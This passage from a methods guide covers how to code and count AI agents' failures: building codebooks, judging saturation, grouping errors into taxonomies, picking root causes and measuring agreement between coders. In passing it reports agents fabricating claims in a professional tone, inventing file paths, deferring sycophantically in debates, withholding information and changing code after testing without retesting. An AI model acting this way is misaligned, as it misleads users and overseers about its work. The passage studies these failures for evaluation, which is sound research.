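These rounds are a form of constant comparison. If no existing code fits a new error, the coder adds one with its own definition, and if a code nearly fits, the coder may reword it. Coders must also be free to reject every code on the list, and *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) provides a label called OTHER for this purpose. The study examined 249 incorrect programs that AI agents had submitted for engineering simulations, to find out how the agents had failed to catch their own mistakes. Whoever chose OTHER had to explain what the existing categories missed. The researchers compared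 these explanations with the original traces and used them to refine the definitions.

Each revision of the codebook puts some of the earlier coding out of date. If the coders split "wrong value" in the third round, they have to return to every case they had already given that label. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) describes doing this whenever a code was added, renamed, split or merged. Coders can find the cases to revisit from a log of the changes, which AutoTraceGT keeps automatically.

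Some disagreements don't call for a revision. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), which also deals with codebooks for language models to apply, recommends changing a codebook only when its rules have a recurring defect that rewording can fix. The unclear line between `1` and "t" is such a defect. If the codebook already excludes differences in capitals and a coder still files "Yes" as a synonym, the coder has made a mistake and the rule can stay. Rewording also can't help when a query correctly answers one reading of an ambiguous question, because someone has to decide whether the study should count that as an error.

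Ma and colleagues traced their repeated disagreements to overlapping codes, definitions that were too abstract, and missing rules for borderline cases. After addressing these problems, they froze the codebook and applied it to 384 failures. Freezing matters because agreement and frequency figures are hard to interpret if a code's meaning changes halfway through.

### A larger procedure

*Reading, Not Thinking*, the study of models that read text from images, worked on a larger scale and used a language model for much of the coding. For each of 1,000 errors, GPT-5.2 wrote a short description of the failure and either reused a code from its running list or proposed a new one. The paper reports that this produced 415 codes, or one for every 2.4 errors.

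Ning and colleagues ended with 40 error types for 2,650 failures. Part of the difference comes from the material, because a SQL query has a limited number of parts that can go wrong, while the image study covered mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The number of codes also depends on how finely the coder separates errors. A coder who gives "subtracts in the wrong order" and "gets the sign wrong after subtracting" separate codes will soon have hundreds.

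In the next phase, GPT-5.2 compared newly sampled errors with the list and classified each one as matching an existing code, needing a new code or requiring a change to an existing description. A person reviewed every proposed addition, merger and change. The comparison stopped when 50 errors in a row had produced no new code. The researchers then deleted codes that had occurred only once, except those they considered conceptually important, and moved the errors under the deleted codes to a miscellaneous category. Finally, an expert grouped the remaining codes into seven main categories.

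### When to stop

A run of 50 errors without a new code gives a fairly weak guarantee of saturation, the point at which further cases stop yielding new codes.

Suppose that a fraction *p* of all failures would need a code that the codebook still lacks. A random failure fits the existing codes with probability 1 − *p*, so 50 in a row fit with probability (1 − *p*)^50. This probability is 5% when *p* is about 5.8%:

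(1 − 0.058)^50 ≈ 0.05

An analyst who codes 50 random failures and finds nothing new can say with 95% confidence that *p*, the share of failures that would need a new code, is below about 5.8%. If *p* were any larger, a run of 50 failures with nothing new would happen less than 5% of the time. As many as one failure in every 17 or 18 could still need a new code.

As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of cases, or 3.0% after 100 cases and 1.0% after 300. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of security flaws in code that AI agents had repaired, continued coding until two consecutive batches of 50 traces produced no new code, which gives a limit of 3.0%. Even if the coders had found nothing new in one of Ning and colleagues' rounds of 40, the limit would have been 7.2%.

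All these figures assume that the analyst chose in advance which cases to test. A coder who checks after every case and stops at the first run of 50 without a new code has many chances to find such a run by luck. If the missing codes make up 10% of failures, but each is so rare that adding one hardly changes that share, a given block of 50 failures has only a 0.5% chance of containing none of them. The chance of such a run somewhere in 1,000 cases is about 40%. The 5.8% limit is therefore too low for the rule in *Reading, Not Thinking*. A better test is to stop, draw a fresh random batch of a size fixed beforehand, and count the failures that need a new code. In a batch of 100, the limit is 3.0% if none do and 6.2% if two do.

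The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, makes use of the cases already coded:

chance that the next failure needs a new code ≈ codes seen exactly once ÷ failures coded

This works because a failure that came last would have had a new code only if no other failure in the sample shared it. If 160 failures have one code each, and six codes have appeared exactly once, then six failures would have looked new if they had come last, so the estimate is 6 ÷ 160, or about 4%. When failures can have several codes, the same division estimates how many new codes to expect per failure.

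Ning and colleagues' final counts can be used to check this. Their first sample and three rounds together contained 160 failures. A random sample of that size from all their failures would contain, on average, about 35 of the 40 error types, with five or six appearing exactly once. The estimate would therefore be about 3.5 new codes per 100 failures, which is about how often the missing types would occur in the remaining failures.

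The analyst has to make this estimate before deleting any rare codes. If a study prunes every code seen once, the estimate will be zero, however much the study has missed. Merging codes also lowers the estimate and lengthens runs without a new code. In the extreme case, a codebook whose only code is "wrong answer" is saturated after one failure. AutoTraceGT stops when two successive rounds of traces add few categories, and it merges new categories into existing ones whenever they are compatible. This merging keeps the codebook tidy but makes saturation come sooner.

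A small *p* also doesn't mean that few error types are missing, since the missing ones may all be rare. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this on 3,211 failed debates in which several AI agents had tried to agree on an answer. Their finished taxonomy has 26 labels at its finest level. They drew random samples of different sizes and checked how many of the labels appeared:

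| Failed debates in the sample | Share of the 26 labels that appeared |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |

The rarest label, sycophancy, applied to only one debate, in which an agent deferred to others instead of judging for itself. These figures are probably too favorable, because the researchers already had the labels. A coder still building the taxonomy may read a debate with a new kind of error and not recognize the error as new.

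How many failures to read therefore depends on the purpose. A few hundred should reveal the common errors a developer would want to fix first. But if an error occurs in one failure per 1,000, a random sample needs about 3,000 failures to have a 95% chance of including it, so anyone worried about a rare and dangerous error should search for it directly. In either case, reaching saturation on one model's failures is weak evidence that the codebook will cover the next model's.

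### Common faults in open coding

An example from *Reading, Not Thinking* shows how easily a code can go beyond the evidence or miss it. The problem is to find how fast a hiker must walk the rest of a 12-mile trail to average 4 miles per hour overall, after walking the first 6 miles in two hours. The correct answer is 6 miles per hour. Given the problem as an image, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "12" and wrote nothing else.

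The code "average-speed problem" would only restate the question's topic. Every failure on this question would get the same code, whatever the model had done, so the analyst would learn no more than by sorting the questions by subject. To test a code, the analyst can ask whether it could apply to a question on a different subject, and whether two different failures on this question could get different codes.

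"Calculation error" and "does not understand averages" are diagnoses of why the model failed. Either may be correct, but the response contains no calculation, and the model could equally have copied the length of the trail. "Gives an answer without any working" describes the response itself, so another coder can confirm it. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* has a category that can be checked in the same way, "unverified post-test modification", for agents that change their code after testing it and don't test it again.

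Coders can still record a cause when the output shows one. *Reading, Not Thinking* instructs them to use the label for factual errors only if they can state both the model's mistake and the correct fact. Ma and colleagues postponed most of the explaining, grouping their codes by root cause only after the codes had stopped changing.

The influence of a list of suggested codes is harder to guard against, because it doesn't show in any single case. Pitre and colleagues asked a language model to label failed debates and gave it examples of suitable labels, including "premature consensus" and "answer drift". Both appear under those names in the final taxonomy, and premature consensus occurs in 60% of the failed debates. It may be that common, but the model might have described some of those debates differently without the suggestion.

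To check the taxonomy, the researchers asked people who hadn't yet seen it to describe what had gone wrong in 200 of the debates. Of the errors they described, 93.4% fitted one of the taxonomy's most specific labels, so it covers most of what people notice unprompted. The check doesn't show that people would have come up with the same labels, or used them as often.

Telling coders how common each category is can also distort the counts. *Reading, Not Thinking* sorted errors into its finished categories using a prompt that included the claim that factual and reasoning errors together cover about 90% of cases. That figure was too high, because by the study's own count, calculation and format errors made up 17% of the errors on text and 25% of those on images. A coder who believed the claim would tend to put doubtful cases into one of the two favoured categories. It is safer to leave expected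 frequencies out of the instructions and to have coders write their notes before they see any list of categories.

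## Grouping codes into a taxonomy, and deciding which error counts

A codebook with dozens or hundreds of codes is too detailed for comparing models or planning repairs, so analysts group the codes into fewer error types. Most studies call this step axial coding. Analysts also need a rule for failures that contain several errors, because the choice of rule can change which error type is most common.

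### Two meanings of axial coding

As Strauss and Corbin define it, axial coding links a category to its conditions, the actions people take, and the consequences, so it can connect dissimilar codes. Studies of AI errors mostly use the term in a simpler sense, to mean grouping similar codes.

The two approaches can arrange the same codes differently. On the question about students' games, all four text-to-SQL systems used the wrong table, the wrong column and the wrong function. An analyst who groups by similarity would put the wrong table with other table errors and the wrong function with other function errors. An analyst who follows Strauss and Corbin would link the two, because the database has two tables about games (the condition), the system picks the wrong one (the action), and so it counts rows instead of adding up a column (the consequence).

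Grouping errors by similarity shows how often systems confuse tables. The causal account suggests that a better choice of table would remove all three errors at once, which is more useful to know but needs checking. If wrong tables lead to wrong functions, wrong functions should be more common in queries that use a wrong table than in queries that use the right one.

Glaser rejected Strauss and Corbin's scheme. In a 1992 book subtitled *Emergence vs Forcing*, he argued that analysts who look for conditions and consequences will find them whether or not they matter, and so force the data into categories chosen in advance. The usual reply is that everybody reads with some expectations, so it is better to state them. Glaser had himself published lists of relations to look for, called coding families, one of which included causes, contexts and consequences.

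In error analysis, it is fairly safe to assume that errors have causes and consequences, since a model produces its output step by step. Starting with a ready-made list of mistakes is a more serious way of forcing the data. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* shows how such a list can enter a study that follows grounded theory closely. The study used about 1,000 reports by agents that search the web and write up what they find. Five language models did the open coding, starting with seed concepts from two earlier studies of agent failures. After merging similar codes and dropping rare ones, the researchers had 51 concepts.

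The axial coding took three rounds. In each, three experts labelled a random subset of 24 or 54 records, then spent about five hours discussing their differences and refining the definitions. This reduced the 51 concepts to 14 categories. In the last step, selective coding, the researchers grouped the 14 categories under three core ones: reasoning, retrieval and generation.

Strictly, selective coding should end with one core category. This study has three, which follow the stages of a research agent's work, and an analyst could have named them before reading any reports. Glaser would probably have called that forcing. Engineers may not mind, because each stage corresponds to a part of the agent they can change. The seed concepts are harder to defend, since the study was meant to avoid depending on earlier literature.

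The researchers then coded 36 records from two agents they had not used to build the taxonomy, and none needed a new category. This is a weak test of saturation, because if the 36 were a random sample of failures, up to about 8% of failures could still need another category.

### Grids, hierarchies and flat lists

Ning and colleagues arranged their 40 error types in a grid. One dimension is the part of the query where the error occurs, such as `WHERE` or `JOIN`, and the other is what the system misunderstood, such as a table, a column or a value. Each label combines the two. In Ba1, B stands for `JOIN`, the lowercase a for a table error, and the number for the first variant, leaving out a table that the query should join. Ba2 is the second variant, joining the wrong table. Da1, using the wrong table in `SELECT`, also has a lowercase a because it is a table error.

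A grid lets the analyst count the same errors both by the part of the query where they occur and by what the system misunderstood. BRIDGE's errors were most often in `WHERE`, which went wrong in 35.1% of its failures. The most common misunderstanding involved tables, at 32.7%. These table errors occurred in `WHERE`, `JOIN` and `SELECT`, so a taxonomy organized only by query part would have split them among three categories. Knowing that the system confuses tables is more helpful for planning a repair than knowing that it makes mistakes in `WHERE`.

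Only 26 of the grid's 78 possible combinations of 13 query parts and six kinds of misunderstanding occur in the taxonomy. For six of the parts, including `UNION`, all the errors involve the same kind of misunderstanding, so the second dimension adds no information. One of the six kinds, "missing or redundant clause or keyword", describes the form of the query more than a misunderstanding of the question.

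A hierarchy puts each error type under a single heading. Analysts can report the broad groups when the narrow types are too rare to compare, but they have to choose one group for a type that could fit in two. In the hierarchy for research agents, generation accounted for over 39% of failures and retrieval for over 32%. The most common generation error was strategic content fabrication, in which an agent writes unsupported claims in a professional tone. If agents fabricate because their searches found nothing, some of those cases could be counted under retrieval instead, which might make retrieval the larger group.

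The simplest taxonomy is a flat list of error types. It suits a small number of types, because coders can remember all the definitions and do not have to choose a group first. But an analyst who later wants broader categories has to create them after seeing the results.

### One failure, several errors

Ning and colleagues gave each query every label that applied, so SmBop's query about the students' games has four. This keeps the most information, but the percentages for the error types add up to more than 100%. Many researchers instead give each failure a primary label, which is the only error type counted for that failure.

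One way to choose it is a fixed order of priority. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMEval-Fair*, tested nearly 60 models on questions from Chinese university examinations and sorted a sample of the wrong answers into five categories. If an answer fitted several, the coder had to take the first that applied:

1. Disciplinary knowledge gap: the model lacks specialist knowledge that the question requires.
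2. Misunderstanding: the model misreads the question or misses a decisive detail, such as the word "first".
3. Logical reasoning error: the model has the knowledge but draws the wrong conclusion.
4. Factual inaccuracy: the model understands the question but states something false.
5. Format failure: the content is right but the form is not what the question asked for.

The first two categories in the order accounted for 47.7% and 39.8% of the failures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that gaps in knowledge and comprehension are the main limits of current models.

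The order of priority makes that conclusion less certain. A knowledge gap takes priority over every other label, so 47.7% is the share of failures in which coders found one. The 39.8% for misunderstanding leaves out every answer that also had a knowledge gap, so the full share could be anywhere from 39.8% to 87.5%. The other three categories received the remaining 12.5% of the labels, but they may have occurred in many more answers. A different order would have given different percentages for the same answers, unless very few of them contained more than one error.

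A second way to choose is to look for the root cause. In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built 125 kinds of visual puzzle that a model solves by clicking and dragging on a screen, such as straightening a crooked photo or pushing crates onto marks. They analyzed 380 failed attempts by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, leaving out five in which Gemini had refused to answer. They defined the root cause as the earliest error that decided the outcome, meaning that the attempt "would most likely have passed without it".

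The coder then classified that error by a fixed series of checks. If the model had misread a screenshot it had already received, the error was one of perception. If it had read the scene correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion, the error was one of reasoning. Anything else was an interaction error, for example when the model advanced an animation by nine frames at once and skipped the moment that showed the answer. The three groups contain ten causes in all.

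Perception accounted for 217 failures (57.1%), reasoning for 135 (35.5%) and interaction for 28 (7.4%). Sorting the failures by what each puzzle was meant to test would have given different results. Of the 63 failures on puzzles meant to test whether a model can mentally rotate, fold or cut an object, 35 came from misreading the screen.

This rule is biased too, toward perception errors. A model has to look at a puzzle before it can reason about it or act, so when an attempt contains two decisive errors, the earlier one will usually be a perception error. Ding and colleagues are probably right that misreading is the largest problem, since its lead is wide. But the 35.5% for reasoning may understate how often these models reason badly, because a model that misread the scene could also have reasoned badly afterwards.

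An invented failure shows how far the rules can diverge. Suppose a benchmark lets a model look facts up, and asks how far a stone falls in its first three seconds on the Moon. The distance is half the Moon's gravitational acceleration (1.6 metres per second squared) times the square of the time:

½ × 1.6 × 3² = 7.2 metres

The model makes three mistakes. It first puts the acceleration at 3.3, then looks it up and corrects it to 1.6. It writes the right formula but doesn't square the 3, which gives 2.4 metres. Finally, it defends this result by claiming that the stone would still be falling at less than one metre per second, when the true speed is 4.8. In *LLMEval-Fair*'s terms, these are a knowledge gap, a reasoning error and a factual inaccuracy.

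A coder who records every error gives the failure all three labels. One who follows the order of priority chooses the knowledge gap, even though the model had already filled it. The root cause is the reasoning error, because the model would have answered 7.2 if it had squared the 3.

Now imagine 100 failures, of which 40 are like this one, 30 contain only a knowledge gap and 30 contain only a reasoning error:

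| Rule | Label for the Moon question | Knowledge gaps | Reasoning errors | Factual inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record every error | All three | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| Fixed priority | Knowledge gap | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Root cause | Reasoning error | 30 | 70 | 0 |

A developer who saw only the priority counts would give the model more reference material, while one who saw the root-cause counts might have it check its calculations. Factual inaccuracies occur in 40 of the failures but appear in neither set of primary labels.

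The root-cause rule doesn't work when correcting any single error would still leave the answer wrong. Suppose the model never looks up the acceleration and also forgets to square the 3, so it answers about 5 metres. Correcting only the acceleration gives 2.4 metres, and correcting only the square gives about 14.9, both of which are wrong. A coder who must choose one error will probably choose the earlier one, which will then be counted as if fixing it alone would have corrected the answer. A separate label for joint causes avoids this.

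The safest practice is for coders to record every error, mark one as primary, and note why they chose it. Analysts can then recount the errors under a different rule later, which they could not do if some errors had never been written down.

### When one mistake causes others

The choice of rule matters more for agents, which may take dozens of steps on one task. An early mistake can cause later ones, and the agent may also detect and correct a mistake. Agents working together can pass mistakes to one another.

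*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied systems in which several language models have separate roles, such as writing a program and testing it. Six experts derived a taxonomy from 150 traces and refined it over three rounds of comparing their labels. The taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups. The published dataset contains more than 1,600 traces from seven systems, labeled using MAST.

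| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design issues | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
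| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking the result incompletely or not at all; checking it incorrectly |

*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) explains that MAST also assigns each failure mode to the stage or stages at which it typically appears (before, during or after the main work), and that a problem from one stage can spread through later interactions.

Some of MAST's groupings are debatable. Failing to ask for clarification and acting against one's own reasoning are grouped under misalignment between agents, but an agent working alone can do both. The failure modes also depend on how the system works. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep private records, whereas the agents studied for MAST share a workspace. Three MAST modes (step repetition, lost conversation history and conversation resets) have no counterpart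 there, and new ones appear, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has a capability it needs.

MAST records which failure modes are present in a trace, and several can come from one chain of events. Suppose a planning agent drops a requirement, a programming agent writes code without it, and a testing agent approves the code. The trace contains both a disobeyed specification and an incorrect verification. Counting both is reasonable, but it makes verification errors common almost by definition, because whenever a system with a final check delivers a wrong result, the check has also failed to catch it.

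In *AgentRx*, a study led by Microsoft researchers, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) annotated the critical failure in each of 170 failed traces, which they define as the first unrecoverable one. Coders first marked every failure in a trace, including those the agent later corrected, and noted the step, a short code and a reason. They then identified the earliest failure from which the agent never recovered and categorized the trace by that failure alone.

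The second pass changes the counts more for some systems than for others. On τ-bench, where an agent handles requests from a shop's simulated customers, the 39 failed traces contained 52 failures, or 1.3 each, so labelling only the critical failure will usually give the same result as labelling every failure. Magentic-One, in which one agent directs several specialists on web and file tasks, had 295 failures in 44 traces, or 6.7 each, so counting only the critical failures excludes most of those marked.

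The taxonomy is a flat list of nine categories, each with yes-or-no questions that help the coder decide:

| Category of critical failure | Meaning | τ-bench | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | The agent departs from its instructions or from a correct plan | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| Invention of new information | It adds, changes or omits information without any basis | 2.6% | 9.1% |
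| Invalid invocation | It calls a tool with missing or malformed inputs | 0% | 0% |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | It draws a wrong conclusion from what a tool returned | 20.5% | 34.1% |
| Intent–plan misalignment | It misunderstands the user's goal and makes the wrong plan | 15.4% | 9.1% |
| Under-specified user intent | It lacks information that it needs from the user | 33.3% | 0% |
| Intent not supported | No tool exists for the requested action | 5.1% | 6.8% |
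| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or an access restriction blocks it | 0% | 20.5% |
| System failure | A tool or service cannot be reached | 2.6% | 2.3% |

Invalid tool calls were never the critical failure in these two systems, or in the third system the researchers used to derive the categories. The coders must therefore have seen them among the failures that agents recovered from. Agents presumably recovered because a rejected call produces an error message, after which they try again. After finalizing the definitions, the researchers coded 45 traces from other sources and found one in which an invalid tool call was the critical failure.

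The definition of an error category can assign responsibility for the failure. Barke and colleagues attribute a third of the failures on τ-bench, the largest category, to missing information from the user. MAST classifies much the same event as the agent failing to ask for clarification. The obvious fix under the first label is to change what users supply, and under the second it is to make the agent ask.

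Four of the nine categories have no equivalent in MAST: invalid invocation, intent not supported, guardrails triggered and system failure. When Barke and colleagues ran their automatic version of the procedure on 1,022 MAST traces, it gave 7.6% of them one of these labels. MAST's coders would have had to leave such cases out or describe them by their effects on the agents.

### Testing a claimed root cause

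Calling an error the root cause means that the attempt would probably have succeeded without it. A coder who has only read the trace can make a well-informed guess about this but cannot confirm it, because the run without the error never took place.

People reading a trace can place the cause of a failure too early. Barke and colleagues re-examined a Magentic-One trace from an earlier benchmark, Who&When, which had marked the web-browsing agent's error as the cause. The system had recovered from that error by switching to an agent that handles files. It failed for good only later, when it made up a file path.

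They can also place it too late. In another trace, the directing agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned its later steps on that basis. A safety filter blocked the run at step 51. The automatic version of AgentRx named the filter as the cause because the block left the most obvious evidence, but the human coders had traced the failure to the agent's false assumption about the download.

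Two sensible definitions of the error that counts can give different answers. Ding and colleagues studied 293 failed puzzle attempts by three models whose full reasoning they could read, and looked for the wrong belief that decided each failure. In 68% of the attempts, that belief appeared within the first two steps. In 58 attempts the model later worked out all or most of the correct solution, but in 36 of these it went back to its first belief. One model worked out where a falling block would land, gave that as its conclusion, and then submitted the cell it had chosen at the start because it was unsure of the height.

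A coder following a rule to count the earliest decisive error would choose the model's original misjudgment of the block's path. If the rule were to count the first error the model didn't recover from, the coder could instead choose the return to that misjudgment, since the model had found the right answer in between. Fixing the original misjudgment would require better perception, while fixing the return would require a model that relies on a calculation over its first impression. The trace doesn't show which repair would have worked.

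Comparing failures with successes helps to weed out weak candidates. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used MAST to label successful as well as failed traces. The mode that differed most between them was incorrect verification:

| Model | Failed traces with incorrect verification | Successful traces with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
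| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful traces contained this error, so finding it in a failed trace is poor evidence that it caused the failure. The gaps between failed and successful traces also overstate the error's effect, because an agent whose final answer is right has had fewer wrong results to approve.

A firmer test is to rerun the agent from the disputed step. The analyst restores the state just before the suspected error, corrects the step and lets the agent continue. As language models vary from run to run, this needs repeating, and it needs a comparison in which the agent continues from the uncorrected step:

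effect of the error = success rate with the step corrected − success rate with the step left as it was

Suppose the agent succeeds in 14 of 20 runs with the correction and in 3 of 20 without it. The correction raises the success rate from 15% to 70%, or by 55 percentage points, so the error mattered a great deal. But the three successes without the correction show that the agent can sometimes recover from the error. The original trace could show only that the agent did not recover in that run.

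The correction should change as little as possible. In the PDF example, the analyst would replace the agent's false belief with the fact that the download had failed. Giving the agent the contents of the PDF would instead test whether it can finish the task once someone has done the difficult part.

TuringSpace carries out part of such a test. The language model that first labelled the failures could run the puzzle's program and replay the attempt, which shows exactly what each click did. A replay cannot show what the player would have clicked if it had read the screen correctly. One author later relabelled all 380 failures, and the published counts use those labels, but the relabelling has the same limit.

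Reruns may also show that a failure has more than one possible root cause. If the planning agent drops a requirement and the testing agent fails to notice, correcting either step might make the run succeed. The convention is to label the earlier error as the root cause, but better testing may be easier to build and may also catch other mistakes.

### What makes a category usable

Neighbouring categories should first be checked for overlap. In *LLMEval-Fair*, a knowledge gap and a factual inaccuracy are hard to separate, because a model that lacks a fact will often state a false one. The order of priority hides this problem by assigning doubtful cases to the knowledge gap. AgentRx separates two of its closest categories by whether the plan itself was correct. It labels a departure from a correct plan as an adherence failure and a wrong plan as intent–plan misalignment.

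Coders must also be able to choose a category from the evidence they have. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three language models only a multi-agent system's final answer and the reference answer. It found that the models could disagree about the cause of an error even when they used identical definitions. Better definitions would not have helped much if the cause lay in a step that none of the models could see. A study limited to final answers should use categories that describe the answers, such as a missing item or a wrong unit, and leave causes to studies that have traces.

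Finally, a category should be narrow enough to suggest a fix. AgentRx's adherence failures include skipping a required action and taking an unplanned one. A reminder of the remaining steps might help with the first, while the second may call for limits on what the agent can do. Splitting the category is worthwhile if coders can tell the two apart and there are enough cases of each to count.

A category can be useful even if no errors fall into it. Ding and colleagues included one for grounding errors, in which a model picks the right target but clicks in the wrong place. None of the 380 failures were grounding errors, so training these models to click more accurately would not have helped on these puzzles.

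Their rule for the crooked photo meets all three requirements. Suppose a model rotates the photo and submits it while it is still three degrees off. If the model received a screenshot of the result and misread it as level, the label is a measurement error, which belongs to perception. If it submitted the photo without receiving one, the label is a missed observation. The trace records which screenshots the model received, so a coder can tell which label applies without guessing at the model's reasoning. Fixing a measurement error requires better vision, while fixing a missed observation requires only an instruction to look again before submitting.

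## Checking that different coders assign the same labels

A rule for applying an error type may be clear only to the person who wrote it. To check this, two or more coders label the same failures without seeing each other's answers, and the analyst measures how often they agree. If they often disagree, the share of failures assigned to each error type depends partly on who did the coding.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

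Suppose two coders each give 100 failures one of three labels:

| | B: perception | B: reasoning | B: format | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: perception** | 45 | 8 | 2 | 55 |
| **A: reasoning** | 6 | 25 | 1 | 32 |
| **A: format** | 1 | 2 | 10 | 13 |
| **Total for B** | 52 | 35 | 13 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of cases to which both coders gave the same label:

*p*ₒ = (45 + 25 + 10) ÷ 100 = 0.80

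Some of this agreement would occur even if the coders ignored the failures and handed out labels at random. A uses "perception" for 55% of cases and B for 52%, so at those rates they would both choose it in 0.55 × 0.52 = 28.6% of cases. Adding the other two labels gives the agreement expected by chance:

*p*ₑ = (0.55 × 0.52) + (0.32 × 0.35) + (0.13 × 0.13) ≈ 0.415

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders achieved:

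κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.415) ÷ (1 − 0.415) ≈ 0.66

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance. The expected chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is only a baseline. It does not estimate how many of the coders' agreements were lucky, because coders who are unsure about a case seldom pick a label at random.

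Kappa also has a margin of error, which studies often leave out. An approximate standard error is

√(*p*ₒ(1 − *p*ₒ) ÷ *n*) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *n* is the number of cases. For the 100 failures this is about 0.07, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.52 to 0.79.

Many papers describe kappa in words using a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. On this scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect. Landis and Koch based these cutoffs on their own opinion, and the range in the example covers both "moderate" and "substantial". The full table of labels is more informative because it shows that 14 of the 20 disagreements are between perception and reasoning, so the boundary between those two labels needs attention first.

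### When one error type dominates

Kappa can be very low even though coders nearly always agree. Suppose that two coders sort another 100 failures into "perception" and "other". They both choose "perception" for 85 and "other" for one, and they disagree on 14, with seven going each way. Raw agreement is 86%. But each coder uses "perception" for 92% of the cases, so chance agreement is already 85.3%:

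*p*ₑ = (0.92 × 0.92) + (0.08 × 0.08) ≈ 0.853

κ = (0.86 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.05

If the 86 agreements had instead been split evenly between the two labels, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.72.

This problem, known as the kappa paradox, is common. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked annotations and found nearly all of them correct. They agreed in 92.6% of cases, yet Cohen's kappa was 0.067. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which evaluates summaries of legal reasoning, reports a kappa of −0.11 on one quality scale, although the raters gave identical marks 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. If one coder gives every case the same label, kappa is zero however often the other agrees, because observed and chance agreement are equal. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms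 described on social media, reports this for some of its samples.

Two common alternatives set the chance baseline differently. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) treats all labels as equally likely, so with two labels it is simply 2*p*ₒ − 1. Gwet's AC₁ assumes less chance agreement when one label dominates. With two labels, its baseline is twice the product of their average shares, here 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 ≈ 0.147. For the same 100 failures, the measures give:

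| Measure | Chance agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Not corrected | 0.86 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.853 | 0.05 |
| PABAK | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| Gwet's AC₁ | 0.147 | 0.84 |

The experts in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* had a PABAK of 0.853, and the paper describes their agreement as substantial. That is a fair description of their overall consistency, but a high PABAK or AC₁ can hide complete failure on the rare label. In the example, each coder found eight "other" failures, and only one was the same. Their agreement on that label is

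2 × 1 ÷ (8 + 8) = 12.5%

compared with 92.4% for "perception". An analyst who wants to know whether perception errors are the largest group can rely on these coders. One who wants to study the other failures cannot, and the low kappa is a useful warning. Both coders would also report the same error share for "other", 8%, so matching totals don't show that coders agree about individual cases.

Analysts should report agreement for each error type as well as overall. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside chance-corrected measures, which can be misleading when one label dominates. Analysts can also add examples of rare error types to the test sample, but the resulting kappa applies to that sample, not to the natural mix of failures.

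### More than two coders, or more than one label

Cohen's kappa compares two coders who each give a case one label. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more. For each case it takes the share of pairs of coders who agree. If three of four coders choose "perception" and one chooses "reasoning", three of the six possible pairs agree, so the case scores 0.5. The average over all cases replaces *p*ₒ in the formula. Chance agreement comes from how often the coders as a group used each label:

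*p*ₑ = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ²

where *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the shares of all assigned labels that went to each of the *k* types.

Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of labels for every case. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible and is the usual choice when some coders have skipped cases or a large team has divided up the work. It compares disagreements instead of agreements:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

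Alpha can also count some disagreements as worse than others. If coders rate the severity of errors from 1 to 5, a 1 and a 5 should count as a worse disagreement than a 4 and a 5. Weighted versions of Cohen's kappa do the same for two coders.

When a failure can have several labels, it is useful to measure how much the coders' sets of labels overlap. The Jaccard coefficient divides the number of labels that both coders chose by the number that at least one of them chose. Suppose one coder gives SmBop's query about the students' games four labels (wrong table, wrong column, wrong function and redundant column), and another gives it only wrong table and wrong function. Their overlap is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Requiring identical sets would count this as complete disagreement. Treating each of the 40 error types as a separate yes-or-no decision would count it as 95% agreement, because the coders agree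 on 38 types, including 36 that neither chose.

Jaccard overlap does not correct for chance agreement, so it is best to report it with a kappa for each error type that is common enough to measure. Ning and colleagues used Jaccard overlap to compare different systems' errors on the same question, but measured agreement between coders with Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. In describing their coding, they do not explain how they applied these two measures to queries with several labels, and the method used can change the result considerably.

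### Reported figures

After the last round of revising the codebook, Ning and colleagues' four coders had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69 and an alpha of 0.67. The two who then coded the full set reached 0.76 and 0.78. Having two people label every case takes a lot of work and is unusual, as most studies double-code only a sample.

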